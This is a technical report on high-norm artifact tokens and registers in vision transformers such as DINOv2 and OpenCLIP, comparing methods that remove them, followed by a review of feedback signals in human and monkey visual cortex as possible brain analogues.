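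Their experiments do not prove it, though. The register part depends on the attention weights $a_j$ as well as the values $v_j$. The giant model has 24 heads and four registers, so it has 96 of these weights per image. Even if every $v_j$ were constant, the weights would vary with the image, and so would the register part. This would reconcile the result with the unchanged accuracy of ViT-g when its registers are constant. The obvious next step is to repeat the analysis with constant registers.

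Removing the registers would not make the attention maps reliable. Lappe and Giese also examined the original DINOv2 models, in which the running vector of [CLS] carries its earlier content past the last attention block. In the giant model, this content far outweighed what the block added from the patches, and [CLS] was already close to its final value one layer before the end. The earlier information must also have come from patches, but a last-layer map cannot show where it came from.

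They therefore recommend building models with neither registers nor a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and using a direct penalty like the one in SINDER to keep patches local. They did not train such a model, and they acknowledge that it might classify images less well. For now, their results are a reason to distrust last-layer attention maps from the largest DINOv2 models, even when the maps look clean. They found no such problem in the Small and Base models.

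## Can high-norm tokens be removed from a model that is already trained?

High-norm tokens can be removed from at least some trained models without changing any weights. This matters because trained registers require a new training run, and Jiang and colleagues found no public OpenCLIP model that had them.

Simply deleting the high-norm tokens does not work. Setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero lowers ImageNet accuracy by 15.7 points, and when Lu and colleagues masked one sink in CLIP, another patch replaced it. Fesser and colleagues found that in pretrained vision transformers, setting a sink's near-zero value to exactly zero barely changed the final patch tokens, but blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. The model still needs somewhere to send that attention, so a repair must either provide another place for it or correct the features afterwards.

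### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues provide that place with an extra token outside the image. They first find the model's register neurons. Then, for each new image:

1. They append a vector of zeros to the input tokens.
2. At each register neuron, they find its highest activation at any position and copy it to the extra token.
3. They set that neuron to zero at every other position, including all the patches.
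4. They run the rest of the network as usual and discard the extra token at the output.

The neurons' output vectors now add up at the extra token, which develops the high norm and attracts the attention. The token's starting vector hardly matters. A linear probe of the token's final vector classifies ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy if the token starts at zero or at the average patch, and 84.6% if it starts with random values. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the activations, which are far larger than the starting values.

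The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear probes on single tokens from DINOv2's ViT-L/14.

| Dataset | [CLS] | Central patch | High-norm patch | Trained register | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

The test-time register starts empty and is not trained, so it must get its information about the class from other tokens through attention. The model may not need that information, since a fixed attention bias also preserves OpenCLIP's accuracy.

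On other tasks, the benefit depends on how much a few wrong patches can worsen the result. Lower depth error is better, and the LOST rows give the percentage of images with a correct box.

| Test | DINOv2-L | With trained registers | With test-time register | OpenCLIP | With test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| ADE20k segmentation | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
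| NYUd depth error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| LOST, VOC 2012 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| LOST, COCO 20k | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

On VOC 2007, the test-time register closes 90% of the gap between the original DINOv2-L and the version with trained registers. That version comes from a separate training run, so its 0.4-point lead on ImageNet may have nothing to do with registers. OpenCLIP barely changes on any of these tests, much as Darcet and colleagues found when they trained it with registers. OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stays at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14.

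### Is a cleaner attention map more accurate?

Jiang and colleagues also turned the last-layer attention of [CLS] into masks that label each pixel as object or background. They compared these masks with human annotations for 4,276 ImageNet images.

| Model | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
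| DINOv2 with test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP with test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

Trained registers lower intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score used for segmentation, by 4.4 points but raise pixel accuracy by 3.8.

These scores can move in opposite directions when the mask becomes smaller. Suppose an object covers 12 of 100 patches. A mask that marks 20 patches, 9 of them on the object, labels 86 patches correctly and has an overlap of 9/23, or 39%. A mask that marks only 4 patches, all on the object, labels 92 correctly, but its overlap is 4/12, or 33%. The second mask looks cleaner because it has no stray spots, but it misses 8 of the object's 12 patches.

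The example uses the overlap for the object alone, and the published figures probably do too. If mean IoU averaged the overlaps for object and background, it would be at least half the pixel accuracy on the same masks, but the mean IoU of 33.9 is less than half the pixel accuracy of 91.4.

It is unclear whether trained registers shrink the masks in this way. Average precision, which ranks pixels without a cutoff, also falls, so the cutoff between object and background is not the whole explanation. Removing isolated bright spots from a map does not necessarily make it a better outline of the object. The test-time register removes DINOv2's spots too, but improves the overlap by only 0.6 points.

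A clean map can still help people see what a model attended to. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model, using 100 register neurons out of about 100,000. They did not pass the register to the language model, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. No single score changed by more than 0.8 points.

The language model's attention to the image became easier to read. In one example, the model had to find the man closest to the camera, and the cleaned attention map showed that it had attended to the wrong place. The evidence for this improvement consists of such examples and doesn't include a test of whether people diagnose errors more accurately with the cleaned maps.

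A later method, *OccamToken* (2026), uses the register's score as a threshold for deciding which image tokens a vision-language model can drop, rather than using the register to clean up the map.

### Training new registers into an old model

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, add registers with a short round of training that needs no labels. They start with two copies of the same model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that receives 16 new registers.

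The method relies on the fact that artifacts do not move with the picture. The teacher processes ten versions of each image, nine of them randomly shifted by up to 15% of its width and height and sometimes flipped. Chen and colleagues move the resulting features back to their original places and average them. An object's features line up across the versions, while the artifacts land in different places and mostly average out. The student sees only the original image and learns to match this average in both direction and length:

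$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(\text{target}, \text{student}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\text{target}, \text{student}).$$

Training updates only the registers, the patch and position embeddings, and the last layer. When the position embeddings and other weights were frozen, a single register brought the student much closer to the target, and registers beyond the fourth added little.

Adding registers without such a target may not be enough. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot model whose image encoder received eight new registers partway through its development. Early in the training that followed, the registers had barely changed and the same grid cells still had outliers. The developers then initialized the registers from the position embeddings of the cells with the worst outliers and gave those cells averaged embeddings. Afterwards, the attention maps followed the objects and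 the robot's grippers. This suggests that position embeddings help determine where the outliers form, at least in that model.

Chen and colleagues' results are less direct evidence about artifacts than they seem, because their teacher for CLIP models also uses NACLIP, an existing change to the last layer that makes each patch attend more to its neighbours. On eight benchmarks where CLIP labels image regions from category names, the average overlap was 32.2 with a basic method, 39.4 with NACLIP and 41.9 with the trained student. NACLIP alone therefore gave most of the student's gain over the basic method.

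They also found that artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP had lower norms than the surrounding patches, whereas Jiang and colleagues found high norms in an OpenCLIP model of the same size. The two groups may have measured different vectors. The student versions of CLIP output value vectors, and the value vectors of OpenCLIP's high-norm patches have low norms, so the same patches could have high norms in one measurement and low norms in the other.

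### Cleaning the features after the last layer

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, leave the network unchanged and correct its output. They trace the artifacts to position embeddings. When they gave DINOv2 position embeddings but no image, similar patterns appeared, and a version of DINOv2 trained without position embeddings showed none. They model the output as

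$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\text{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\text{pos}}),$$

where $f$ is the image content, $g$ is a pattern that depends only on position, and $h$ is whatever depends on both.

For each image, they extract features from 768 random crops and fit small networks to separate the three parts. A given part of the scene should have the same $f$ in every crop, while $g$ should stay at the same grid position. This takes 100 to 160 seconds per image, so they use it only to prepare 10,000 training examples. They then train one extra transformer block to predict the clean features directly. Preparing the examples one after another would take about 280 to 440 hours, and training the block takes about two hours on eight GPUs.

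The extra block raised DINOv2-B's ADE20k score from 47.3 to 48.7. It also improved a DINOv2-B with trained registers, from 48.2 to 49.3, so it must correct something that registers do not. But the correction is not specific to artifacts, because averaging many views improves features by itself. In a test on the separated features, combining the crops without modelling the artifacts raised the segmentation score from 65.4 to 67.8, compared with 70.9 for the full method. Averaging may also explain part of Chen and colleagues' gains.

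An object detector trained on features with the position patterns removed did no better than one trained on the original features. Yang and colleagues suspect that it needed the lost position information to place its boxes. When they added a fixed position signal to the cleaned features, detection scores were 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than with the original features.

With LOST, the share of correct boxes on VOC 2007 rose from 30.8% to 58.0% for DINOv2-B. The original model scored 30.8, 35.9 and 23.4 on the three LOST datasets, exactly the figures that Jiang and colleagues give for unmodified OpenCLIP. Three matches between different models are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the papers may contain a copying error. The finding that test-time registers do not improve OpenCLIP's LOST scores is therefore uncertain.

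Chen and colleagues compared their method with denoising on four Base-sized models, using linear readouts. Each cell gives the ADE20k segmentation score, then the depth error.

| Model | Original | Denoised | Self-distilled registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.8 / 0.684 | 36.4 / 0.680 | 38.1 / 0.675 |
| OpenCLIP | 37.7 / 0.685 | 36.7 / 0.681 | 39.3 / 0.678 |
| DFN-CLIP | 36.8 / 0.686 | 35.8 / 0.685 | 39.2 / 0.677 |
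| DINOv2 | 47.8 / 0.457 | 48.9 / 0.433 | 48.7 / 0.431 |

Denoising matches self-distillation on DINOv2 but lowers the segmentation scores of OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to denoising's assumption that artifacts stay at fixed positions, which holds better for DINOv2. Their own tests cover only dense tasks, so they don't show whether a student trained to match patch features still classifies images as well as the original model.

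### Editing attention while the model runs

A simpler approach is to leave the high-norm tokens in place and stop [CLS] from attending to them. *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering* (2024) does this in the last layer. For every artifact patch $k$ in the set $A$, each head replaces the score between [CLS] and that patch with the lowest score that [CLS] gives any patch:

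$$s_{0k} \leftarrow \min_{j} s_{0j} \qquad (k \in A).$$

The edit changes one row of scores per head and requires no training. Jiang and colleagues note that it improved the grouping of similar images. It can't improve segmentation, because it leaves the patch tokens unchanged.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) applies a related edit to image tokens that become sinks inside a language model. It removes the part of each token's key that attracts attention and leaves the token's query and value unchanged. In four models with such sinks, the largest share of image attention that any one token received fell about tenfold. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterward.

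However, the amount of attention on the object stayed the same, and the freed attention went to the sink at the start of the text. The map looked more accurate because its brightest point had disappeared. In two small models that had no visual sinks to remove, the edit lowered accuracy by up to seven points.

The table compares these methods with SINDER, the weight repair by Wang and colleagues.

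| Method | What changes | Main cost | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time register | Activations of 10 to 100 neurons, one extra token | A search for the neurons | Object discovery, attention maps |
| Self-distilled registers | New registers, embeddings and last layer | 100 epochs of training on four GPUs | Segmentation, depth |
| Denoising | One extra block after the network | Preparing 10,000 images, then training the block | Segmentation, detection, object discovery |
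| Last-layer attention edit | [CLS] attention scores | Almost none | Image clustering |
| SINDER | Singular values in ten layers | Six hours on one GPU | Segmentation, depth with a simple readout |

For a model with a clear group of high-norm tokens, a test-time register is the natural first choice because it takes little compute, is easy to undo and acts where the high norms form. However, it leaves one high-norm token in the network, and Jiang and colleagues tested it mainly on OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

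### Gating and modified softmax

The remaining methods change the attention formula so that a head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes registers, which move the sink, from these changes, which aim to prevent it from forming. Most of these methods are meant for a new training run rather than for repairing a trained model.

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two versions and tested both on a vision transformer. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and then cuts them off at zero and one:

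$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\ \zeta \ge 1.$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.01$, every attention weight below about 1% becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.5%, so its output is zero. Gated attention instead multiplies each head's output by a number between zero and one, which a small learned function computes from the current token.

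They trained a ViT-S/16 on ImageNet with each version and then stored its weights and activations as 8-bit numbers, which saves memory and energy. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If these must cover the range from −359 to 359, neighbouring values are about 2.8 apart, so a coordinate of 1 is rounded to zero.

| Attention | ImageNet (%) | Largest activation | ImageNet at 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
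| Standard | 80.75 | 359 | 69.24 |
| Clipped softmax | 80.89 | 73.7 | 79.77 |
| Gated | 81.01 | 79.8 | 79.82 |

Both changes made the largest activations four to five times smaller and prevented most of the loss at 8 bits. Bondarenko and colleagues did not test segmentation or object discovery, so these results do not show whether the changes affect the quality of the patch features.

Fesser and colleagues tested segmentation with a ViT-L trained for 50 epochs without labels. Gating reduced the number of sinks with near-zero values from 0.25 per image to none, but increased the number that add a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80. The ADE20k score rose from 21.2 to 21.6, and the VOC 2012 score fell from 60.1 to 59.5.

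They then added a separate route for shared information, which pools all tokens into one vector and returns it to each token through another gate, and penalized ordinary attention for doing the same job. Combined with gating, these changes reduced the shared-vector sinks to 0.53 per image and gave the best segmentation scores, 21.7 and 61.0. However, fewer sinks do not guarantee better features. Without gating, the new route left only 0.04 of these sinks per image, but ADE20k fell to 18.1 and ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

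Sparse attention, which makes each token's interactions more selective but still lets it reach the whole image, has also been tested in vision. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) reports that it improves segmentation with DINO's ViT-S/16 without reducing accuracy on whole images. Small DINO models have no high-norm tokens, so the improvement must come from fixing a different problem, which the paper identifies as the spread of image-wide content into patches.

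For other variants, the evidence comes from language models. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate in a 15-billion-parameter model cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that such gates also weaken the gradients flowing back through a sink's value, which fits Chen, Lin and Yao's account of massive activations.

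*FROST* (2026) reports that Softmax1, which adds one to the softmax denominator, suppresses attention outliers in a language model. Softmax1 is equivalent to an attention bias whose key and value are both zero, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-2 still developed massive activations with that bias. The *FROST* result, from one language model, is therefore weak evidence that Softmax1 would prevent high-norm patches in a vision transformer.

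Adding such a change to a trained model is harder because its weights have already adapted to ordinary softmax. Bondarenko and colleagues report that adding gates while fine-tuning larger pretrained models can reduce outliers, but those were language models. The household robot's developers gave every attention layer a learned sink with its own value when they added the registers. The robot's attention maps improved, but because the developers made several changes at once, the contribution of the learned sinks is unknown.

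## Does visual cortex carry scene-wide information in regions that receive no informative input?

Parts of human visual cortex carry information about regions of a scene from which they receive no direct input. Researchers can tell which photograph surrounds a blank white rectangle by looking only at activity in the cortex that represents the rectangle. They can also use activity in the cortex that represents the centre of gaze to tell what kind of object is off to the side. These findings are the closest candidates for a brain analogue of high-norm tokens, which also contain little information about their own patch and a lot about the rest of the image.

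Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1. V1 maps the visual field so that neighbouring points activate neighbouring patches of cortex, and each hemisphere represents the opposite half of the field. Each neuron responds directly only to a small part of the field, its receptive field. V1 sends signals to V2 and then to higher areas. Petro, Smith and colleagues explain that these higher areas process broad regions of the visual field and recognize scenes, objects and faces, often regardless of location. Higher areas also send signals back to earlier ones. This cortical feedback, like lateral connections within V1, can bring a V1 neuron information about distant parts of the scene. Smith and Muckli (2010), in *Nonstimulated early visual areas carry information about surrounding context*, note that even in early sensory areas, most of a neuron's input comes from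 other cortical neurons.

### Decoding a scene from behind an occluder

Smith and Muckli showed people three scenes, each with a white rectangle covering one quarter of the image. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Activity in the part of visual cortex that represents the covered quarter carried enough information for a classifier to tell the surrounding scenes apart.

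The covered quarter looked the same in all three scenes, so the information must have come from the visible parts. V1 contributed most of the effect. Smith and Muckli also found that the activity patterns were related to those the region produced when it received part of a scene directly.

Some of the selected cortex might have responded to the visible image just outside the rectangle. *Scene Representations Conveyed by Cortical Feedback to Early Visual Cortex* (2019), a later experiment with 24 scenes, addressed this by mapping the receptive field of each voxel, the small block of tissue that is the unit of an fMRI scan. It excluded every voxel whose receptive field was not completely inside the quadrant. The paper concluded that line drawings can describe the information that reaches the hidden region.

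*Non-stimulated regions in early visual cortex encode the contents of conscious visual perception* (2021) used moving patterns that people see in one of two ways, with perception switching spontaneously between the two. The current percept could be decoded from parts of early visual cortex that the pattern did not stimulate. Because the image stayed the same, image differences cannot explain this result, although lateral signals from the stimulated cortex might.

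### Which layers carry the information?

Feedback tends to end in different layers of the cortex from the input that arrives from the eyes. Muckli, De Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Feedback to Superficial Layers of V1*, therefore repeated the occlusion experiment with a scanner that could separate six cortical depths. The scenes showed a car on a street, people at a market and a ship in a harbour. The researchers kept only voxels that responded to a checkerboard in the covered quarter and not to one around it.

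With the full scenes, the classifier worked at every cortical depth in all four participants, and accuracy peaked at 80% in the middle depths. With the covered scenes, the results depended strongly on depth.

| Depth below the cortical surface | Participants with significant decoding of the covered scene |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 of 4 |
| 26% | 3 of 4 |
| 42% | 2 of 4 |
| 58% | 0 of 4 |
| 74% | 1 of 4 |
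| 90% | 1 of 4 |

The tests used a 5% threshold without correction for multiple tests, so about one of the 24 results would be significant by chance even if no depth carried information. The two significant results at the deepest levels came from the same participant and may be due to chance. A significant result in all four participants at the outermost depth is very unlikely to be due to chance.

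Large veins on the surface of the cortex make this kind of scan more sensitive there, which could exaggerate the signal from the outer layers. But the peak for full scenes was in the middle layers in the same scans, so the veins can't be the whole explanation. Muckli and colleagues also rescanned the participants with a method that is less sensitive to veins. It gave no consistent results in two people, even for full scenes, but in the other two, information about the covered scenes was again in the outer part of V1.

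fMRI leaves another uncertainty. It reflects the energy used by a neuron's input branches and by inhibitory cells, so a scene could alter the signal without changing what V1 neurons send to other areas. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The representation of occluded image regions in area V1*, addressed this by recording the electrical spikes of V1 neurons in monkeys. In electrode recordings from 211 V1 sites in two macaques, a classifier could identify a partly covered scene even when the visible parts lay outside the neurons' receptive fields. The effect is therefore not just an artifact of blood flow.

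### A summary of the scene or a guess about the missing part?

Muckli and colleagues' second experiment gives evidence about what the information represents. They trained a classifier to tell two partly covered images apart, then tested it after moving the surrounding picture by 2 or 8 degrees of visual angle (2 degrees is roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length). The classifier still worked in the outer half of V1 in all four participants after the 2-degree shift, but it failed after the 8-degree shift.

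If the hidden region carried a label such as "crowd" or "car", the larger shift should have made little difference. The failure at the larger shift suggests that the information is coarse but tied to a place, as it would be if the cortex were estimating what lies behind the rectangle. But with four participants, the study could have missed a weak general signal.

A classifier trained on activity from covered scenes could also identify full scenes, but one trained on full scenes could not identify covered ones. Muckli and colleagues suggest that the feedback is a coarser version of the pattern that direct input would produce. *Retinotopic biases in contextual feedback signals to V1* (Bennett, Petro and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the feedback as an automatic sketch of the hidden content, sent to the place where that content should be.

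When part of an image is hidden, the corresponding region of V1 seems to gain an estimate of the missing content. High-norm tokens in DINOv2's ViT-g do nearly the opposite, losing information about their own image patches.

### Objects at the edge of view

A second set of experiments found information about objects in cortex that represents a part of the visual field where the objects did not appear. Williams and colleagues (2008), in *Feedback of visual object information to foveal retinotopic cortex*, studied cortex that represents the fovea, the centre of gaze. According to *The Role of Foveal Cortex in Discriminating Peripheral Stimuli* (2022), participants looked at the centre of the screen while two unfamiliar objects appeared at diagonally opposite positions, more than five degrees from the centre. Both objects came from the same one of three invented categories, called smoothies,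 spikes and cubies, and participants judged whether they were identical.

The category could be decoded from foveal cortex, although no object had appeared at the fovea. This held wherever in the periphery the objects were, and the cortex for other unstimulated locations carried no such information. Participants whose foveal cortex carried more information tended to do better at the task, although this correlation does not show that one caused the other. Williams and colleagues ruled out eye movements, responses to the fixation cross and spillover from nearby regions as explanations.

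Whether foveal cortex carried the information also depended on the task. *Late disruption of central visual field disrupts peripheral perception of form and color* (2020) reports that the information was absent there when participants judged the colour of the same objects, even though a higher area that responds to objects still carried it. So feedback to foveal cortex does not automatically copy whatever the higher area represents.

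Chambers, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Is delayed foveal feedback critical for extra-foveal perception?*, tested whether disrupting foveal cortex affects perception elsewhere in the visual field. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, a brief magnetic pulse that disrupts activity in the cortex below it. Stimulation 350 to 400 milliseconds after objects appeared in peripheral vision made people worse at telling them apart. Direct input from the eyes should have reached the cortex well before then, so the late effect suggests feedback.

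Visual distractors can have a similar effect. In *Disruption of foveal space impairs discrimination of peripheral objects*, a distractor at the centre of gaze impaired discrimination most when it appeared about 100 milliseconds after the targets. A peripheral distractor at that time did not have this effect, which makes general distraction a less likely cause. The timing differs from that of the magnetic pulses, but the methods also differ. Experiments with visual noise at the fovea suggest that the critical period depends on how much processing the peripheral objects need.

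The purpose of the feedback is less clear. In the 2020 experiment, late disruption of central vision also impaired judgements of peripheral colour. Williams and colleagues had found no object information in foveal cortex during a colour task, which suggested that the fovea helps only with shape, and the 2020 result counts against that idea. Foveal cortex might still have carried colour information in their task, which a test for object category would miss.

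Foveal feedback may also prepare for the next eye movement. In *Feedback of peripheral saccade targets to early foveal cortex*, participants started to move their eyes towards an object, which vanished before they could look at it directly. The object could still be decoded from foveal cortex, and the decoding depended on its shape but not on its semantic category. The eye movement would normally have brought the object to the fovea a moment later, so the feedback may again be an estimate of local content, in this case content that is about to arrive.

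### Remembered orientations across V1

Working memory is a third candidate. In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) asked people to remember one of two striped patterns with different orientations. After the patterns had disappeared, a decoder using activity in V1 to V4 identified the remembered pattern with an average accuracy above 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

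Ester, Serences and Awh asked in 2009 whether this information stays in the part of the map that had responded to the pattern. According to *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction* (2026), they could decode the remembered orientation from both the hemisphere opposite the pattern and the hemisphere on the same side. The hemisphere on the same side represents the other half of the visual field, so the pattern had not directly stimulated its V1.

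This information is widespread in regions without relevant input, rather than summarised in a few selected places. V1 has neurons tuned to every orientation throughout its map, so feedback could favour those tuned to the remembered orientation across the whole map without giving any of them a new role.

However, the memory signal differs in format from the signal for current vision, even when both are present at once. *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices* (Xu, 2025) compared activity for the same objects when they were targets to remember and when they were distractors on the screen, during the same delay. A classifier trained on one type of activity was less accurate on the other, in both early visual cortex and higher areas.

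### Early visual cortex as a blackboard

The proposal closest to Darcet and colleagues' account comes from Roelfsema and de Lange (2016). They suggest that higher areas use feedback to write intermediate results to early visual cortex, where other areas can read them later. Early visual cortex would then act as a blackboard, a design from computer science. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* (2021) defines a blackboard as a central store that independent processes can write to and read from to solve a problem together.

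V1 would be useful in this role because its map is detailed. A higher area might recognize a figure without representing exactly where its edges are, and feedback to V1 could mark the places that belong to the figure. Other areas could then use the marked places to guide the eyes or answer a question about the figure.

Early visual cortex can carry several kinds of content besides input from the eyes. *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex* (2014) found that it carries information about the category of a sound, even with no picture present. However, decoding this information doesn't show that another brain area uses it. The same limitation applies to linear probes of high-norm tokens.

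Most of the evidence that other areas read from early visual cortex comes from experiments that disrupt it. *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* (2012) cites magnetic stimulation experiments in which V1 and V2 were necessary for perceiving natural scenes over a long period, even after higher visual regions no longer were. This would be expected if late stages of vision depend on the blackboard. But V1 also relays input from the eyes, so disrupting it may just degrade that input. The foveal experiments are more specific, because the peripheral objects had not stimulated the disrupted cortex.

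For occluded scenes, it is less clear why higher areas would need to read from V1. Smith (2025) found that responses to partly hidden objects in early visual cortex depended more on the visible features, while responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a higher area, followed the inferred features. If the higher area already represents the hidden part, V1's weaker representation may add little. Later processes that need precise locations might still use the V1 representation.

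### How close is the parallel with high-norm tokens?

None of the studies described here compares these regions with high-norm tokens, and most appeared before Darcet and colleagues described the tokens in 2023. The comparison is therefore this report's own assessment of separate findings. *A self-supervised deep neural network for image completion* (2021) reports that activity patterns in occluded V1 and V2 resemble those in an artificial network trained to fill in missing parts of images, which supports the idea that these regions estimate local content.

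The clearest difference is what happens to local information. In CLIP, moving the high norms onto a written word reduced the word's influence as much as painting over it. The occlusion experiments could not show such an effect in cortex, because the white rectangle left almost no local information to erase. Their results at different cortical depths suggest that cortex may not need to erase it, since direct input is clearest in the middle layers and feedback in the outer ones. A token has to hold both local and scene-wide information in one vector.

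Bennett and colleagues found an effect closer to overwriting. They covered central and peripheral parts of images and asked participants to identify either the foreground object or the background scene. Background information normally reached both foveal and peripheral V1. A sufficiently demanding object task disrupted it at the fovea, where the researchers instead found some evidence of object information when the images were naturalistic. Both kinds of information had come from elsewhere, so the effect is competition between two feedback signals rather than a loss of local input. When a distractor appears at the fovea, the local input seems to interfere with the feedback, which is the reverse of what happens at a high-norm patch.

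There is also no evidence that the cortex selects places because they are redundant. In the occlusion studies, the researchers chose where to put the rectangle. In the foveal studies, the site was always the centre of gaze, whatever the picture contained. Foveal cortex is therefore more like a trained register, which has a fixed place in the sequence, than like a patch of sky that becomes high-norm. But unlike a register, it also processes detailed visual input whenever the eyes are open.

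An experiment could test for redundancy directly by keeping the input to one part of V1 the same while changing its surroundings. A plain blue square could appear either within a larger blue area or surrounded by detailed texture, with one of several objects far from the square. If the cortex reused regions with redundant input to carry scene-wide information, the object should be easier to decode from the part of V1 that represents the square when the surroundings were also blue. The test would need to exclude neurons near the square's border, which would respond to the texture.

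The signals also differ in size. High-norm tokens in ViT-g have roughly ten times the norm of ordinary ones. Harrison and Tong could decode orientation even in people whose overall activity had fallen to baseline. Muckli and colleagues also describe activity from direct input and activity from feedback as very different in amplitude. A classifier can use small differences between voxels, so successful decoding does not imply a strong response.

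Average activity could hide a stronger response in a few neurons. *Modulation of Activity in Human Visual Area V1 during Memory Masking* (2011) suggests that suppression of other neurons could cancel out increased activity in those tuned to the remembered feature. A talk abstract in World Wide's *Contextual Signals* reports that feedback strongly drives neurons in mouse V1 when their input from the retina is missing. Strongly driven neurons are not necessarily outliers, though, and a fair comparison would need the distribution of responses across neurons with and without direct input.

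The closest parallel is that disrupting the site impairs performance in both systems. A magnetic pulse to foveal cortex impairs the perception of peripheral objects, and setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero lowers its accuracy. Neither result shows that performance fell because information was lost. In OpenCLIP, substituting a constant value restored accuracy, so the network needed the tokens but not image information from them. The magnetic pulse is more like setting the neurons to zero, because it both removes information and disturbs the tissue's normal state. A comparable test in the brain would replace the activity of foveal cortex with its average over many objects, which no one can yet do.

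The experiments with distractors could come closer to testing whether the content of the information in foveal cortex matters. If the brain uses that information to compare peripheral objects, an object from the wrong category at the fovea should bias people's answers in a particular direction. A general loss of accuracy could also occur if any disturbance there impairs performance.

### Why a neuron cannot be reassigned like a token

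A vision transformer applies the same weights, and so the same MLP neurons, at every position. A patch token can therefore come to hold almost any vector. Other tokens attend to it through its key, wherever it is, so the information can be in a different place for each image. This is why another patch could become the sink when Lu and colleagues masked the original one, and why Jiang and colleagues could move a high norm to a randomly chosen patch.

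A V1 neuron's inputs give it a particular receptive field and preferred features, and its outputs go to particular cells. These connections can change with learning, but they do not reorganize for each new photograph. If a neuron tuned to vertical edges in the lower right of the visual field began to fire whenever the scene was a harbour, it would affect the cells that receive its signals in much the same way as if a vertical edge had appeared there, unless some other signal distinguished the two cases.

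Feedback is therefore most useful when it fits what neurons already represent. Estimates of hidden edges fit, as does a boost to neurons tuned to a remembered orientation. Foveal feedback fits only partly, because the neurons may still represent shape but the shape is at a different location. The brain would need to distinguish it from an object at the centre of gaze. The late timing and the separation between layers could help, but the foveal experiments have not shown that later areas use either.

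## Does cortex have anything like register neurons, massive activations or an attention bias?

The most likely counterparts in visual cortex are neurons that prefer no particular image feature (for register neurons), a few neurons that fire much faster than the rest (for massive activations), and a form of normalization whose formula resembles softmax with an extra constant (for the attention bias). Each resemblance is only partial, and the evidence is indirect because neuroscientists made most of the relevant recordings for other purposes.

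### Neurons without a preferred feature

A search for preferred image features would miss the role of a register neuron. Many neurons in cortex look untuned in such a search because they show no preference for the feature that the experiment varies. In mouse V1, they make up roughly 20% to 50% of the main excitatory neurons, depending on the layer.

A neuron that looks untuned in one experiment may still respond to the image. Dechery and MacLean (2018), in *Functional triplet motifs underlie accurate predictions of single-trial responses*, recorded large populations in mouse V1 and note that changing any one feature, such as the direction of a moving bar, leaves many neurons unaffected. Those neurons may respond to some other feature, and they may also carry information that doesn't show up in an average firing rate. In rat auditory and frontal cortex, neurons with no obvious response to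 sensory input or the task still carried significant information in the timing of their spikes, according to a study covered in Neuroscience News' *‘Silent Type’ Cells Play Greater Role in Brain Behavior Than Previously Thought* (2019).

Even a neuron that ignores the stimulus completely can be useful, as Zylberberg (2017), in *Untuned but not irrelevant*, argues. Suppose that one neuron's firing rate rises by one unit for each unit of the stimulus, and a second neuron's rate does not depend on the stimulus at all. Both rates vary randomly with variance $s^2$, and the random parts have a correlation of $\rho$. The precision with which a weighted sum of the two rates can recover the stimulus, known as the linear Fisher information, is

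$$J = \frac{1}{s^2\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The second neuron adds nothing if $\rho$ is zero, raises the precision by a third if $\rho$ is 0.5, and raises it more than fivefold if $\rho$ is 0.9. It measures the shared noise, which a downstream neuron can subtract from the first neuron's response.

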